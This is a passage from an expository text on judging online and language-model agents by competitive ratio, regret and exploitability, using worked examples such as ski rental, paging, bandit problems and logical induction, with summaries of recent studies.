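where σ is an input, cost(A, σ) is what agent A pays on it, and OPT(σ) is the offline optimum. An agent with a ratio of 2 never pays more than twice what perfect foresight would have cost. If the agent makes random choices, its cost on an input is the average over those choices. The formula divides the two costs, whereas *regret* subtracts one total from another.

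### Ski rental

A skier can rent skis for $1 a day or buy them for $B, and doesn't know how long the season will last. Each morning the skier learns only whether the season has ended. A company that can pay for software by the month or buy it outright has the same problem.

If the season lasts N days, the offline optimum is the smaller of N and B, because a skier who knew N would either rent throughout or buy on the first day. Under any rule without random choices, the skier buys on a fixed day t if the season lasts that long. The skier pays N if the season ends before day t, and otherwise t − 1 in rent plus B.

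Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024), in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, call buying on day B the *break-even* rule. If the season ends before day B, the skier has only rented, which is optimal. If it lasts B days or more, the skier pays B − 1 + B, compared with an optimum of B. The competitive ratio is therefore

(2B − 1) / B = 2 − 1/B,

or 1.9 when B is 10.

No other rule without random choices does better. If the skier buys on any day t, the season might end that evening, and the skier will have paid t − 1 + B.

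- If t is at most B, the optimum is t, and the ratio is 1 + (B − 1)/t. This is lowest when t = B, where it equals 2 − 1/B.
- If t is more than B, the optimum is B, and the ratio is 1 + (t − 1)/B, which is more than 2 − 1/B.
- If the skier never buys, the ratio is N/B in a long season and has no limit.

With B = 10, the worst cases for four rules are:

| Buys on | Worst season | Cost | Offline optimum | Ratio |
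|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1 day | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Day 5 | 5 days | 14 | 5 | 2.8 |
| Day 10 | 10 days or more | 19 | 10 | 1.9 |
| Day 20 | 20 days or more | 29 | 10 | 2.9 |

An evaluator who knew how often each length of season occurs could compare average costs instead, and might prefer a different rule.

### Why chance helps

The proof depends on the season ending on the day the skier buys. If the skier picks that day at random, no single season is the worst for every pick. Suppose B is 10 and the skier buys on day 5 with probability 0.4 and on day 10 with probability 0.6. In a five-day season the expected cost is 0.4 × 14 + 0.6 × 5 = 8.6, which is 1.72 times the optimum. In a season of ten days or more it is 0.4 × 14 + 0.6 × 19 = 17, or 1.7 times the optimum. All other seasons give lower ratios, so this rule has a competitive ratio of 1.72.

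The best random rule spreads the chance of buying over the first ten days so that the ratio is the same however long the season lasts. This requires each day up to the tenth to add the same amount to the expected cost. Day N adds $10 times the chance of buying that day, plus $1 times the chance that the skier is still renting. These amounts are equal if each day's chance of buying is 10/9 of the previous day's. The chance then rises from 5.9% on day 1 to 15.4% on day 10, and the ratio is 1.54. For larger values of B, the ratio rises towards e/(e − 1), about 1.58, where e ≈ 2.718. Anna Karlin and colleagues discovered this rule, and no rule has a better guarantee.

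The guarantee covers only the average. In a five-day season, the best random rule for B = 10 has a 37% chance of costing at least twice the optimum. *Controlling tail risk in two-slope ski rental* (2025) describes a stricter standard that also limits the probability that the ratio exceeds a chosen figure. This limit matters most for an agent that makes an expensive choice only once. Randomising also fails if the length of the season can depend on the agent's choice. A supplier that discontinues a product as soon as the agent buys it can still force a ratio of at least 1.9.

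### Searching for an agent's worst input

If an agent decides only from the number of days so far and always behaves the same way, the evaluator can run it through one long season, see which day it buys, and calculate its exact ratio with the formulas above. A language-model agent might also read price lists, emails and weather reports, any of which could affect its choice. Nobody can test every combination, so the evaluator has to search for the worst cases. One method is to change the season's length or the wording of a message, keep the changes that raise the ratio, and repeat.

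A search gives only a lower bound on the true ratio. Suppose an evaluator tests an agent that buys on day 5 in seasons of 3, 10 and 30 days. The ratios are 1, 1.4 and 1.4, so the evaluator misses the ratio of 2.8 that a five-day season would produce. An upper bound needs a proof that covers every input. Such a proof is easy for a rule that consists of one number, but not for a policy encoded in billions of numbers.

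If a search finds worse inputs for one agent than for another, the evaluator therefore can't conclude that the second agent is safer, because the search for the first may have been more thorough. But if a search finds a ratio of 2.8 for an agent, that agent must have a worse guarantee than the break-even rule, whose ratio is provably 1.9.

If the agent's answers vary from run to run, the evaluator has to estimate its average cost on each input from several runs. The evaluator then has to rerun the worst input and score only the new runs, so that bad luck during the search for that input doesn't inflate the ratio.

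The offline optimum can also be hard to calculate. In *bin packing*, an agent packs items of different sizes into as few bins as possible, and finding the best packing is NP-hard even when all the items are known in advance. Suppose an agent that sees the items one at a time uses 12 bins, and the evaluator later finds a way to pack them into 10. The optimum is at most 10, so the agent's competitive ratio is at least 1.2.

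### Few tests of language models

No published test appears to score a language-model agent by its competitive ratio. The closest work measures average costs or results on benchmark problems.

*Bellman Language Models* (2026) simulates a coding agent that chooses its next move without seeing some relevant facts. The simulation has only 46 states, few enough to calculate the expected minutes per task for any way of choosing. Claude Opus 5.5, making quick judgments, averaged 32.96 minutes per task. The earlier Claude Opus 5, which reasoned about what each move would reveal, averaged 32.21. A table of the best move for each visible state, calculated from the true probabilities, averaged 29.94, and a controller that knew the hidden facts averaged 18.82.

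Opus 5.5 took 1.75 times as long as the controller that knew everything, and the table took 1.59 times as long. Most of Opus 5.5's gap therefore comes from missing information, and only a small part comes from choices that the table would improve. When the researchers had the model estimate the probabilities and a standard algorithm make the choices, the average time was 29.94 minutes, as good as with the true probabilities. These averages come from one simulated world and don't show how badly the model could do in another.

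Other researchers ask language models to write decision rules. Baek (2026), in *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, gave models problems in managing stock, queues and product ranges. On almost all the test problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol matched or beat the best method in recent papers, even when it had to write its algorithm before seeing the problems. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026) tests model-written rules for bin packing on public benchmarks and on random item sizes. Neither study gives a guarantee for inputs outside its tests, but a short written rule is much easier to analyse than the model that wrote it, so someone could try to prove such a guarantee.

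### Three paging rules with the same ratio

Two rules can have the same competitive ratio and perform very differently in use. The standard example is *paging*. A computer has a fast memory with room for k pages of data and a larger, slower memory. When a program requests a page that isn't in the fast memory, which is a *fault*, the computer has to fetch it, and may have to remove something to make room. The cost is the number of faults. Three possible rules are:

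- *least recently used* (LRU): remove the page that the program has gone longest without using
- *first in, first out* (FIFO): remove the page that has been in the fast memory longest
- *flush when full*: empty the whole fast memory and start again.

The offline optimum removes the page whose next use is furthest in the future. *Amortized Efficiency of List Update and Paging Rules* (Sleator and Tarjan, 1985) compared LRU with this optimum and proved that no online rule has a better guarantee than LRU's ratio of k. The other two rules also have a ratio of k.

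No rule without random choices can have a ratio below k. If a program uses k + 1 pages and always requests the one missing from the fast memory, the online rule faults every time. The offline optimum faults at most once in k requests, because it removes the page whose next request is furthest away, and the program requests all the other pages first. LRU's ratio is never worse than k. Any series of requests can be divided into stretches that each use k different pages, with a new stretch starting when the program requests another page. LRU faults at most once per page in each stretch, or k times. The offline optimum has to fault about once per stretch, because a stretch and the request after it use k + 1 different pages, which is more than the memory can hold.

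Now suppose the fast memory holds 100 pages, and a program loops many times through the same 99. It then requests one new page that it will never use again, returns to its loop, and later requests another new page. After the first few rounds, the average number of faults per new page is:

| Rule | Faults per new page | Competitive ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Offline optimum | 1 | 1 |
| LRU | 1 | 100 |
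| FIFO | 50.5 | 100 |
| Flush when full | 100 | 100 |

LRU always removes the previous new page, which the program no longer needs, while flush when full throws out the whole loop each time. Real programs also tend to reuse recent pages, which is why engineers prefer LRU and its variants. In experiments, LRU's faults exceed the offline optimum by a small factor that doesn't grow with the size of the memory. The competitive ratio does grow with it, so LRU gets a worse score on a computer with more memory, even though it never faults more often there.

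Random choices reduce the ratio much more in paging than in ski rental. The best possible ratio with random choices is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k for a cache that holds k pages, which is about 5.2 when k is 100.

The competitive ratio does distinguish between rules in some problems. Sleator and Tarjan also studied a list in which finding the item in position i takes i steps. One rule moves each requested item to the front, and another swaps it with the item before it. If someone alternately requests the last two items in a list of 100, starting with the last, the swapping rule keeps exchanging them and takes 100 steps each time. The move-to-front rule takes only 2 steps per request after the first two. Sleator and Tarjan proved that the move-to-front rule always stays within a constant factor of the optimum, while the swapping rule has no such guarantee.

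### Limiting the worst case

One reply to the paging example is to exclude unrealistic inputs. In 1994 Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou proposed judging an agent against a limited class of probability distributions over inputs. The agent's score is its expected cost divided by the expected offline optimum, under the worst distribution in the class. This is the ordinary competitive ratio if the class contains every distribution, and it reflects average performance in a known environment if the class contains only one. They proved that LRU has the best possible ratio among rules without random choices when the class caps the probability that any given page comes next.

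An evaluator who uses this method needs reasons for including some distributions in the class and leaving out others. Choosing a class requires less knowledge than specifying the exact frequencies of inputs, but somebody who prefers a particular rule could choose a class that favours it.

Another approach gives the agent a little information. Cardas, Perotin and Simon (2026), in *Ski Rental with Uniform Stochastic Signals*, add a signal that is equally likely to arrive at any time between the season's start and its end. Only its arrival time carries information, and an early signal suggests a short season. The best ratio falls from 2 to about 1.478 for rules that make no random choices, and from 1.58 to about 1.438 for rules that do. A rule that uses the signal without randomising therefore has a better guarantee than the best random rule without the signal.

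*Beyond Worst-Case Online Algorithms via Input Subsampling* (Banerjee, Jiang and Munagala, 2026) examines whether bad inputs stay bad after random deletions. In one problem, an agent sees offers one at a time, knows in advance how likely each value is, and can accept only one. It must accept or reject each offer before seeing the next. Suppose the first offer is $1 for certain and the second is $100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing. The agent can expect $1 whether it takes the first offer or waits for the second. Someone who could see both offers before choosing would expect 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 1 = $1.99, so the ratio is 1.99, close to the worst possible value of 2.

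Now suppose each offer disappears half the time, and the agent knows the odds but not which offers will disappear. It takes the $1 if that offer remains and otherwise waits for the second, for an expected $0.75. Someone with foresight expects about $1.00, so the ratio falls to 1.33. Banerjee and colleagues prove that no input of this kind can keep the ratio close to 2 at two different rates of deletion. In paging, however, an input can stay just as hard after deletion. If every request is a random choice among k + 1 pages, so is every request that remains.

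An evaluator who has found a bad input for an agent could run the same check by making small changes to the input. If the changes remove the problem, the agent is less likely to meet it by accident, although an opponent could still construct it on purpose. Young proved a related result for paging, which is that for any series of requests, LRU does much better than its ratio at most memory sizes. This helps explain why the ratio is too pessimistic, but it doesn't show that LRU is the better rule, because the result also holds for FIFO and flush when full.

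### Adding a forecast

A skier with a weather forecast could trust it, and buy skis on the first day if it predicts at least B days of skiing or rent throughout if it doesn't. This is optimal when the forecast is right. But if B is 10, the forecast predicts five days and the season lasts 200, the skier pays 20 times the optimum.

In 2018, Kumar and colleagues published a rule that uses a forecast without relying on it completely. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets how much the skier trusts the forecast, with lower values meaning more trust. If the forecast is for B days or more, the skier buys on day λB, and otherwise on day B/λ, rounding up in both cases. The ratio is at most 1 + λ if the forecast is right and at most 1 + 1/λ however wrong it is. Researchers call the first bound *consistency* and the second *robustness*.

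With B = 10 and λ = 0.5, the skier buys on day 5 or day 20, and the bounds are 1.5 and 3:

| Forecast | Actual season | Cost | Offline optimum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 days | 14 | 10 | 1.4 |
| 30 days | 5 days | 14 | 5 | 2.8 |
| 5 days | 5 days | 5 | 5 | 1.0 |
| 5 days | 30 days | 29 | 10 | 2.9 |

The break-even rule guarantees a ratio of at most 1.9 without a forecast. The new rule's ratio is at most 1.4 when the forecast is right and 2.9 when it is wrong. Its average ratio is therefore certain to be below 1.9 if the forecast is right more than two-thirds of the time. Choosing the day at random improves both guarantees. For a large B and λ = 0.5, they are about 1.27 and 2.54.

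The forecaster could be a language model, as long as any free text it produces is first converted into a number. The bound of 3 holds for any number, so a developer can build an agent with a proven worst case, without understanding the model, by letting the model make the forecast and leaving the purchase to the fixed rule. The better bound applies only if the model's forecasts are accurate. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, found that guarantees for systems with a language model as the forecaster "remain sparse".

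Zhao and colleagues point out that the usual ratios also omit the price of forecasts, and propose adding it to the agent's cost while leaving the offline optimum unchanged. An agent that pays for a forecast then can't match the optimum, however accurate the forecast is. For example, if a forecast costs $1, an agent that pays for a correct one and then rents for a one-day season spends $2, twice the optimum.

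### Unknown deadlines and faster machines

The competitive ratio compares an agent that lacks information with one that has it, and usually ignores the time that computation takes. Russell and Subramanian apply a similar kind of guarantee to computation, in the looser version of bounded optimality that they call *asymptotic bounded optimality*. Let V\*(l, M, n) be the lowest value that program l achieves on machine M in any environment of complexity n. The program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are fixed numbers k and n₀ such that

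V\*(l, kM, n) ≥ V\*(l′, M, n)

for every other program l′ and every n above n₀, where kM is a machine k times as fast, or with k times as much memory. In other words, the program might need better hardware, but the same improvement is enough for every problem above a certain size.

This definition makes it possible to handle a deadline that the agent doesn't know. The agent runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best ones for 2, 4, 8 and so on, and keeps the latest result. Suppose the deadline turns out to be 5 seconds. The program for 8 seconds is at least as good as the one for 5. Running all four programs takes at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds on the original machine, so a machine four times as fast finishes within 3.75 seconds, before the deadline.

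The same argument works for any deadline D of at least 1 second. One of the programs is for a deadline between D and 2D, and all the programs up to that one take less than 4D in total. A machine four times as fast therefore always finishes them in time. Doubling is the best rate of increase for a schedule like this. If each program took 1.5 or 3 times as long as the one before, the machine would have to be up to 4.5 times as fast.

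Russell and Subramanian apply this to their agent with three rules, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give recommendations of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The best program for a deadline of 1 second does nothing, the best for 2 or 4 seconds runs rule 1, and the best for 8 seconds runs rule 3. On the faster machine, the agent has a recommendation of quality 0.2 after half a second and one of quality 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. At every moment, this is at least as good as what the original machine could have ready.

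If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time up to 10 seconds, the doubling program scores 0.5525, compared with 0.25 for the best program on the original machine. Most of that gain comes from the faster machine. A program designed for this range of deadlines would score 0.5775 on the same machine, so preparing for every possible deadline lowers the score by only about 4%.

An evaluator can use the doubling schedule to test how well a language-model agent copes with interruption. The evaluator first tells the agent that it has 1,000 tokens and records its score, then stops it without warning after 4,000 tokens on similar tasks. If the second score is clearly lower, the agent would probably have done better by following the schedule, restarting with budgets of 1,000, 2,000 and so on. The comparison assumes that a larger announced budget doesn't make the agent's answers worse.

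Asymptotic bounded optimality is too coarse for many comparisons. A program can satisfy the definition whether it needs no extra speed or a machine 1,000 times as fast. Russell and Subramanian accept this looseness unless the speed factor k is enormous, much as computer scientists ignore constant factors when comparing algorithms. But someone paying for an agent's computation would care about a factor of four.

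### Extra speed in place of foresight

Theorists also use faster machines to make competitive ratios more informative. In *resource augmentation*, the online agent gets more speed or memory than the offline optimum it is compared with. Sleator and Tarjan did this for paging. If LRU has room for k pages and the offline optimum has room for only h, the ratio falls from k to

k / (k − h + 1).

When LRU has 100 pages of memory and the optimal algorithm has 50, the competitive ratio is 100/51, or about 1.96. For someone buying hardware, this means that LRU with twice the memory will have at most about twice as many page faults as an algorithm with perfect foresight and the original amount.

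Bala Kalyanasundaram and Kirk Pruhs made the method well known in 1995 with a scheduling result. Their scheduler shares one processor among jobs without knowing how long each will take. If all the jobs are present at the start and the aim is to minimize the sum of their finishing times, giving every job an equal share of the processor has a competitive ratio of 2. For example, ten one-hour jobs all finish after ten hours, for a total of 100. Running them one at a time gives 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55, so the ratio is 1.82.

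The problem is much harder if jobs arrive over time and the cost is the total time between each job's arrival and its completion. At equal speed, the ratio of any such scheduler can grow without limit as the number of jobs increases. Kalyanasundaram and Pruhs proved that a scheduler that always works on the jobs that have had the least processing so far has a ratio of at most 1 + 1/ε if its machine is faster by a fraction ε. The ratio is at most 11 with 10% more speed, 3 with 50% more and 2 with a machine twice as fast.

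Both this result and the doubling schedule use extra speed to make up for something the agent doesn't know, either the length of a job or the time of a deadline. Extra speed works because it lets the agent recover the time it wastes on a wrong guess. It doesn't help the skier, who won't know when the season will end no matter how long they think each morning.

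## Regret and inexploitability: comparison with rival strategies

Even the best rule for renting or buying skis can cost far more than perfect foresight. An evaluator can ask for less, and compare an agent only with strategies it could have followed without knowing the future. *Regret* is the difference between an agent's total result and that of the best strategy in a stated set, judged in hindsight. In the simplest version, each strategy in the set repeats one action in every round:

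Regret(T) = Σ cost_t(a_t) − min over a of Σ cost_t(a),

where both sums run over rounds 1 to T, a_t is the agent's action in round t, and cost_t(a) is what action a costs in that round. Suppose an agent chooses a delivery route each day, and the delays in minutes are:

| Day | Bridge | Tunnel | Agent's choice | Agent's delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | bridge | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | tunnel | 6 |
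| 3 | 3 | 8 | tunnel | 8 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | bridge | 9 |
| 5 | 1 | 7 | bridge | 1 |
| Total | 25 | 30 | | 34 |

The best fixed choice was the bridge, so the agent's regret is 34 − 25 = 9 minutes, or 1.8 minutes a day. Regret can be negative. An agent that happened to pick the faster route every day would lose 15 minutes, so its regret would be 15 − 25 = −10 minutes.

### What "no regret" means

An agent has *no regret* if its average regret per round tends to zero or below as the rounds continue, whatever the losses are. Its total regret may keep growing, as long as it grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

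An agent that never chooses at random can't guarantee low regret. Suppose it chooses between two actions in each round. An opponent who knows its rule can assign a loss of 1 to the action it is about to take and 0 to the other. After 100 rounds, the agent's total loss is 100. The total losses from always taking the first action and always taking the second would add up to 100, so the smaller of them is at most 50. The agent's regret is therefore at least 50.

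A standard algorithm called *Hedge* avoids this by choosing at random. It gives each action a weight, multiplies that weight by e^(−η × loss) after every round, and picks actions with probabilities proportional to their weights. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and η is chosen to suit the number of rounds, T, its expected regret with N actions is at most √(T × ln N / 2). With two actions, this limit is 5.9 after 100 rounds and 59 after 10,000, so the limit on average regret per round falls from 0.059 to 0.0059. With 1,000 actions, the limit after 10,000 rounds is 186.

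An agent can have low regret and still decide badly if every rival is poor. Suppose an agent predicts rain or no rain each day, it rains on half of all days, and the agent is right half the time. Its regret is about zero compared with "always rain" and "always dry". If the evaluator adds a rival that follows a barometer and is right 90% of the time, the agent's regret over 10,000 days rises to about 4,000 wrong predictions.

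Regret can also mislead when others react to the agent, because the formula ignores how their behavior would have changed if the agent had acted differently. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual betrayal. A player who betrays a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets nothing. The opponent cooperates first and then copies the agent's last move. Over 100 rounds, an agent that always cooperates earns 300. Betraying the opponent every time would have earned 500 against the same moves, so the agent's regret is 200. An agent that always betrays earns only 104 but has zero regret.

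### Regret and the competitive ratio

The competitive ratio divides the agent's loss by its rival's instead of taking the difference, as regret does. An agent that loses 1,010 when its rival loses 1,000 has the same regret as one that loses 11 when its rival loses 1, but the ratios are 1.01 and 11. Regret also usually compares the agent with the best fixed action, and the competitive ratio with someone who knows the whole future. In the route example, that person would lose 15 minutes that week and the agent loses 34, so the agent's ratio is 34/15, or about 2.3.

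Evaluators can combine these choices in different ways. *Dynamic regret* subtracts the all-knowing rival's time from the agent's, which gives 34 − 15 = 19 minutes. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026), a benchmark of agents that sell in auctions, compares each agent with an all-knowing rival by both ratio and difference. It splits the difference into profit lost by failing to win a sale and profit lost by winning at too low a price. A reported regret is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the rival.

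*A Tale of Two Metrics* (Andrew, Barman and colleagues, 2015) proves that in one class of problems no agent can do well on both regret and competitive ratio. In each round, the agent chooses a point in a continuous range, such as how much computing capacity to run. It incurs one cost that depends on the point and another for moving from its previous point. The costs have limited steepness and are *convex*, which means that their graphs are straight or curve upwards. In the worst case, either the agent's regret grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds, or its competitive ratio has no fixed upper limit.

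A simplified version of one of their proofs shows why. A shop can keep an extra server on or off, and each switch costs $1. Each busy day with the server off costs 50 cents in lost sales, and each quiet day with it on costs 50 cents in electricity. The agent sees each day's demand before it decides. An opponent sets the demand in stretches of 300 days. In each stretch, the days are busy until the agent turns the server on or 100 days have passed. The rest are quiet.

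If the agent leaves the server off throughout, it loses $50 per stretch, while someone with foresight would pay $2 to switch it on and off. If the agent turns the server on, the opponent starts the quiet days at once. The agent has then saved 50 cents but must pay at least $2, so it ends up at least $1.50 worse off than a shop that never uses the server. To keep its average regret near zero, the agent must therefore leave the server off in almost every stretch, which makes its ratio about 25. The opponent can make the ratio as high as it likes by lengthening the busy periods. The theorem also covers agents that move partway or choose at random.

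This version of regret includes the cost of moving. Andrew and colleagues prove similar results for the usual definition, which leaves that cost out. They don't settle whether the conflict remains when costs are random instead of chosen to hurt the agent. For choices along a single line, they also give a compromise algorithm with a setting θ of at least 1. Its ratio is at most 1 + θ, and over a long run its regret grows at most in proportion to T/θ. Raising θ from 1 to 9 cuts the limit on regret to a ninth but raises the limit on the ratio from 2 to 10.

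### Do language models have regret?

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, tested mainly GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In each round, a model saw the past losses of two actions, whether or not it had chosen them, and gave a probability for each action. The prompts didn't mention regret. The losses were random, drifted steadily, or rose and fell in waves.

In most cases the models' average regret fell over time, and GPT-4 sometimes did better than standard no-regret algorithms. In runs of 500 rounds, the researchers fitted total regret to a power of the number of rounds. With uniformly random costs, the exponent was 0.85 for GPT-4o and 0.60 for a standard algorithm. Ten times as many rounds would therefore multiply GPT-4o's regret by about 7 and the algorithm's by about 4. Results were similar in six well-known two-player games and in 100 randomly generated games with three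 or four players.

Park and colleagues knew of no principled way to test for no regret over a finite number of rounds, so they devised two tests of their own. One checks whether average regret usually falls from one round to the next. The other fits total regret to a power of the number of rounds and checks whether that power is below 1. An agent with a total regret of t + 10 after t rounds would pass both. Its average regret falls every round, from 11 after the first to 1.02 after 500, but it stays above 1, and no regret requires it to approach zero. The tests are therefore better at detecting failure than at confirming success.

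GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo failed on two simple sequences. In one, the action with the lower loss alternated, with some noise in the losses. In the other, the researchers waited for the model's probabilities, then assigned a loss of 10 to the action it favoured and 0 to the other. An agent that always puts 70% on its favourite loses 7 per round on average. One of the two fixed actions loses at most 5 per round on average, so the agent's regret grows by an average of at least 2 per round. An agent that keeps its probabilities close to 50% avoids this.

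To correct such failures, Park and colleagues proposed a *regret-loss*, which trains a model directly to lower its regret on sequences of costs, without labels for the right actions. The regret of small models trained this way grew slowly on both sequences. For a very simple one-layer model, they proved that this training can produce a known no-regret algorithm. In a follow-up, *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents* (2025), Park, Chen and colleagues repeatedly train a language model on its own low-regret decisions.

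*The Hidden Game Problem* (2025) explains that if every player in a game has no regret, the overall pattern of play approaches a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which no player would gain by committing in advance to a single action. A stricter measure, *swap regret*, lets the rival replace each of the agent's actions separately. In the route example, taking the tunnel on the agent's bridge days would have saved 4 minutes, and taking the bridge on its tunnel days would have saved 9. The agent's swap regret is therefore 13 minutes, compared with an ordinary regret of 9. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) extends the training loss to this measure.

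### When the agent sees only its own results

Most agents never learn what the options they rejected would have brought. Researchers study this situation with *bandit problems*, named after slot machines, in which the agent sees only the reward for the option it chose, so it has to spend some rounds exploring options that may be worse. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) found that language models explored satisfactorily in only one set-up, which used GPT-4, let the model reason in text, and gave it a summary of past results. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) tested exploration separately from exploitation, which means using what has been learned. All the models tested were worse than a simple linear regression at exploitation, but they were good at suggesting which options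 to try when there were many options with meaningful descriptions.

Such descriptions can also mislead. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, had models choose repeatedly among three fields with yields of 75, 50 and 25. They divided each agent's regret by that of an agent that always picks the worst field, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The fields had either meaningless names or the names "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", which were either correct or had the first and last swapped:

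| Agent | Meaningless names | Correct names | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| UCB1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

UCB1 is a standard algorithm that doesn't use names and favours options it has seldom tried. Each field's yield stayed the same throughout this test, so one try of each was enough to find the best. An agent that tried each field once and then stayed with the best would score 0.15 over ten rounds. With swapped names, Qwen and OLMo mostly chose by name rather than by yield. Whether that is a bad policy depends on how often names mislead in the environment. From these figures, Qwen has a lower average regret than UCB1 if they mislead less than about 18% of the time.

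The models explored much more when rewards were negative. This is harder to defend, because subtracting 100 from every reward leaves the regret of every choice unchanged.

Small models often settle on one option too early. In *DORA Explorer*, Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B for 500 rounds. With no randomness in its output, the model chose the best option only 10% of the time and had a regret of 90, compared with 17.6 for a UCB algorithm. More random word choice cut the model's regret to 34.6. The researchers' own method, which has the model list several different actions and choose among them with decreasing randomness, cut it to 28.7.

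*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment which suggests that longer reasoning helps more with drawing conclusions than with exploring. One of four buttons lit up red 90% of the time and the others 50%. Players pressed buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, then guessed which was the 90% button. Perfect play succeeds in 67.8% of games, while people and the best models succeeded in about 61%. In eight models, extended reasoning reduced the loss from wrong conclusions by 10.9 percentage points, but the loss from poorly chosen presses by only 3.0. Every model chose its presses less well than people did.

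*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, reasoning agents eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium when a game repeats forever. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) studies single games and scores a strategy by its *exploitability*, roughly how much an opponent who knows the strategy could gain from it. For example, an agent that plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, loses an average of 0.25 points per round to someone who always plays paper. In that paper, training on small games with solved examples raised a model's success rate on larger, unseen games from 2% to 61%.

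Many of the models in these tests are small or cheap by the standards of late 2026, so the results are better evidence of what to test for than of how well the strongest agents do. An agent that can run code could also run UCB1 instead of choosing for itself. *When Do We Need LLMs?* (2026) supports leaving the choice to an algorithm. When a language model estimated the value of options and a separate algorithm chose among them, the combination did at least as well as a model that chose directly. On a purely linear numerical problem, a specialised algorithm without a language model learned fastest.

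### Beliefs that nobody can exploit

An evaluator can also judge an agent's beliefs by whether anyone could make a guaranteed profit by betting against them. The earlier agent that was 60% confident both of rain and of no rain would fail this test. But a rule against all sure losses is too strict for a real agent, because it requires the agent to know every logical consequence of its beliefs. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. This follows from arithmetic, so the laws of probability require an agent to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has never calculated the digit.

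Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, propose a weaker rule. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a reasoner that gives it a probability of 50% buys and sells shares at 50 cents. Each day, a slow mechanical process adds to a list of proved statements. A *trader* is a strategy for buying and selling shares, and it is *efficiently computable* if it can work out its orders for day n in time polynomial in n. Small changes in price must not cause sudden jumps in its orders.

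Each day, one can value a trader's holdings in every way consistent with the statements proved so far. The trader *exploits* the reasoner if these values, over all days, have a lower limit but no upper limit. A reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

Suppose a reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and the proof appears on day 10. A trader that buys one share a day risks at most $4.50 before then. After 1,000 days it has made $500, and its profit grows without limit, so it exploits the reasoner. If the reasoner instead raises the price to $1 on day 1,001, the trader's profit stops at $500, so this doesn't count as exploitation.

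Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can be a logical inductor. Its probabilities converge, and in the limit they obey the laws of probability. If a program can quickly generate a series of true statements that are hard to prove, the inductor's probability for the nth statement on day n approaches 1, even if the proof won't appear for years. If no efficient method can predict the digits of π, its probability on day n that the nth digit is a 7 approaches 10%.

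None of this limits how wrong the reasoner can be on a given day. It can assign nonsense probabilities for the first million days and still satisfy the definition. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as impractical and point out that it doesn't use its resources efficiently or make decisions. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no usable estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a task.

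### Bounded inductive rationality

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, apply a similar idea to decisions. In each round, an agent chooses an option and estimates its reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. A *hypothesis* is a rule that recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* for a set of hypotheses if it meets two conditions:

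- *No overestimation*: in the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- *Coverage*: if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. It may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

For example, suppose an agent chooses each round between a sure payment, which alternates between 0.4 and 0.6, and a bet that pays a distant binary digit of π (0 or 1). If a hypothesis recommends the sure payment and promises exactly that amount, the payment always matches the promise, so the agent can't keep estimating less. If the agent can't predict the digits, it also can't keep estimating less than a hypothesis that recommends the bet and promises slightly under 0.5. The agent's estimates therefore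 rise to at least 0.5 when the sure payment is 0.4, and to at least 0.6 when it is 0.6. Because the agent can't overestimate in the long run, it has to earn at least 0.55 on average. Either option alone averages 0.5, so an agent could have no regret compared with always choosing the same option and still earn less than 0.55.

More generally, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such an agent eventually averages at least as much as any guaranteed payment it can efficiently identify, and at least as much as the average payoff of any option whose payoffs it can't predict. They build such an agent by running an auction in each round, in which hypotheses with limited budgets bid the rewards they promise. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. The agent always needs somewhat more computation than the hypotheses it covers.

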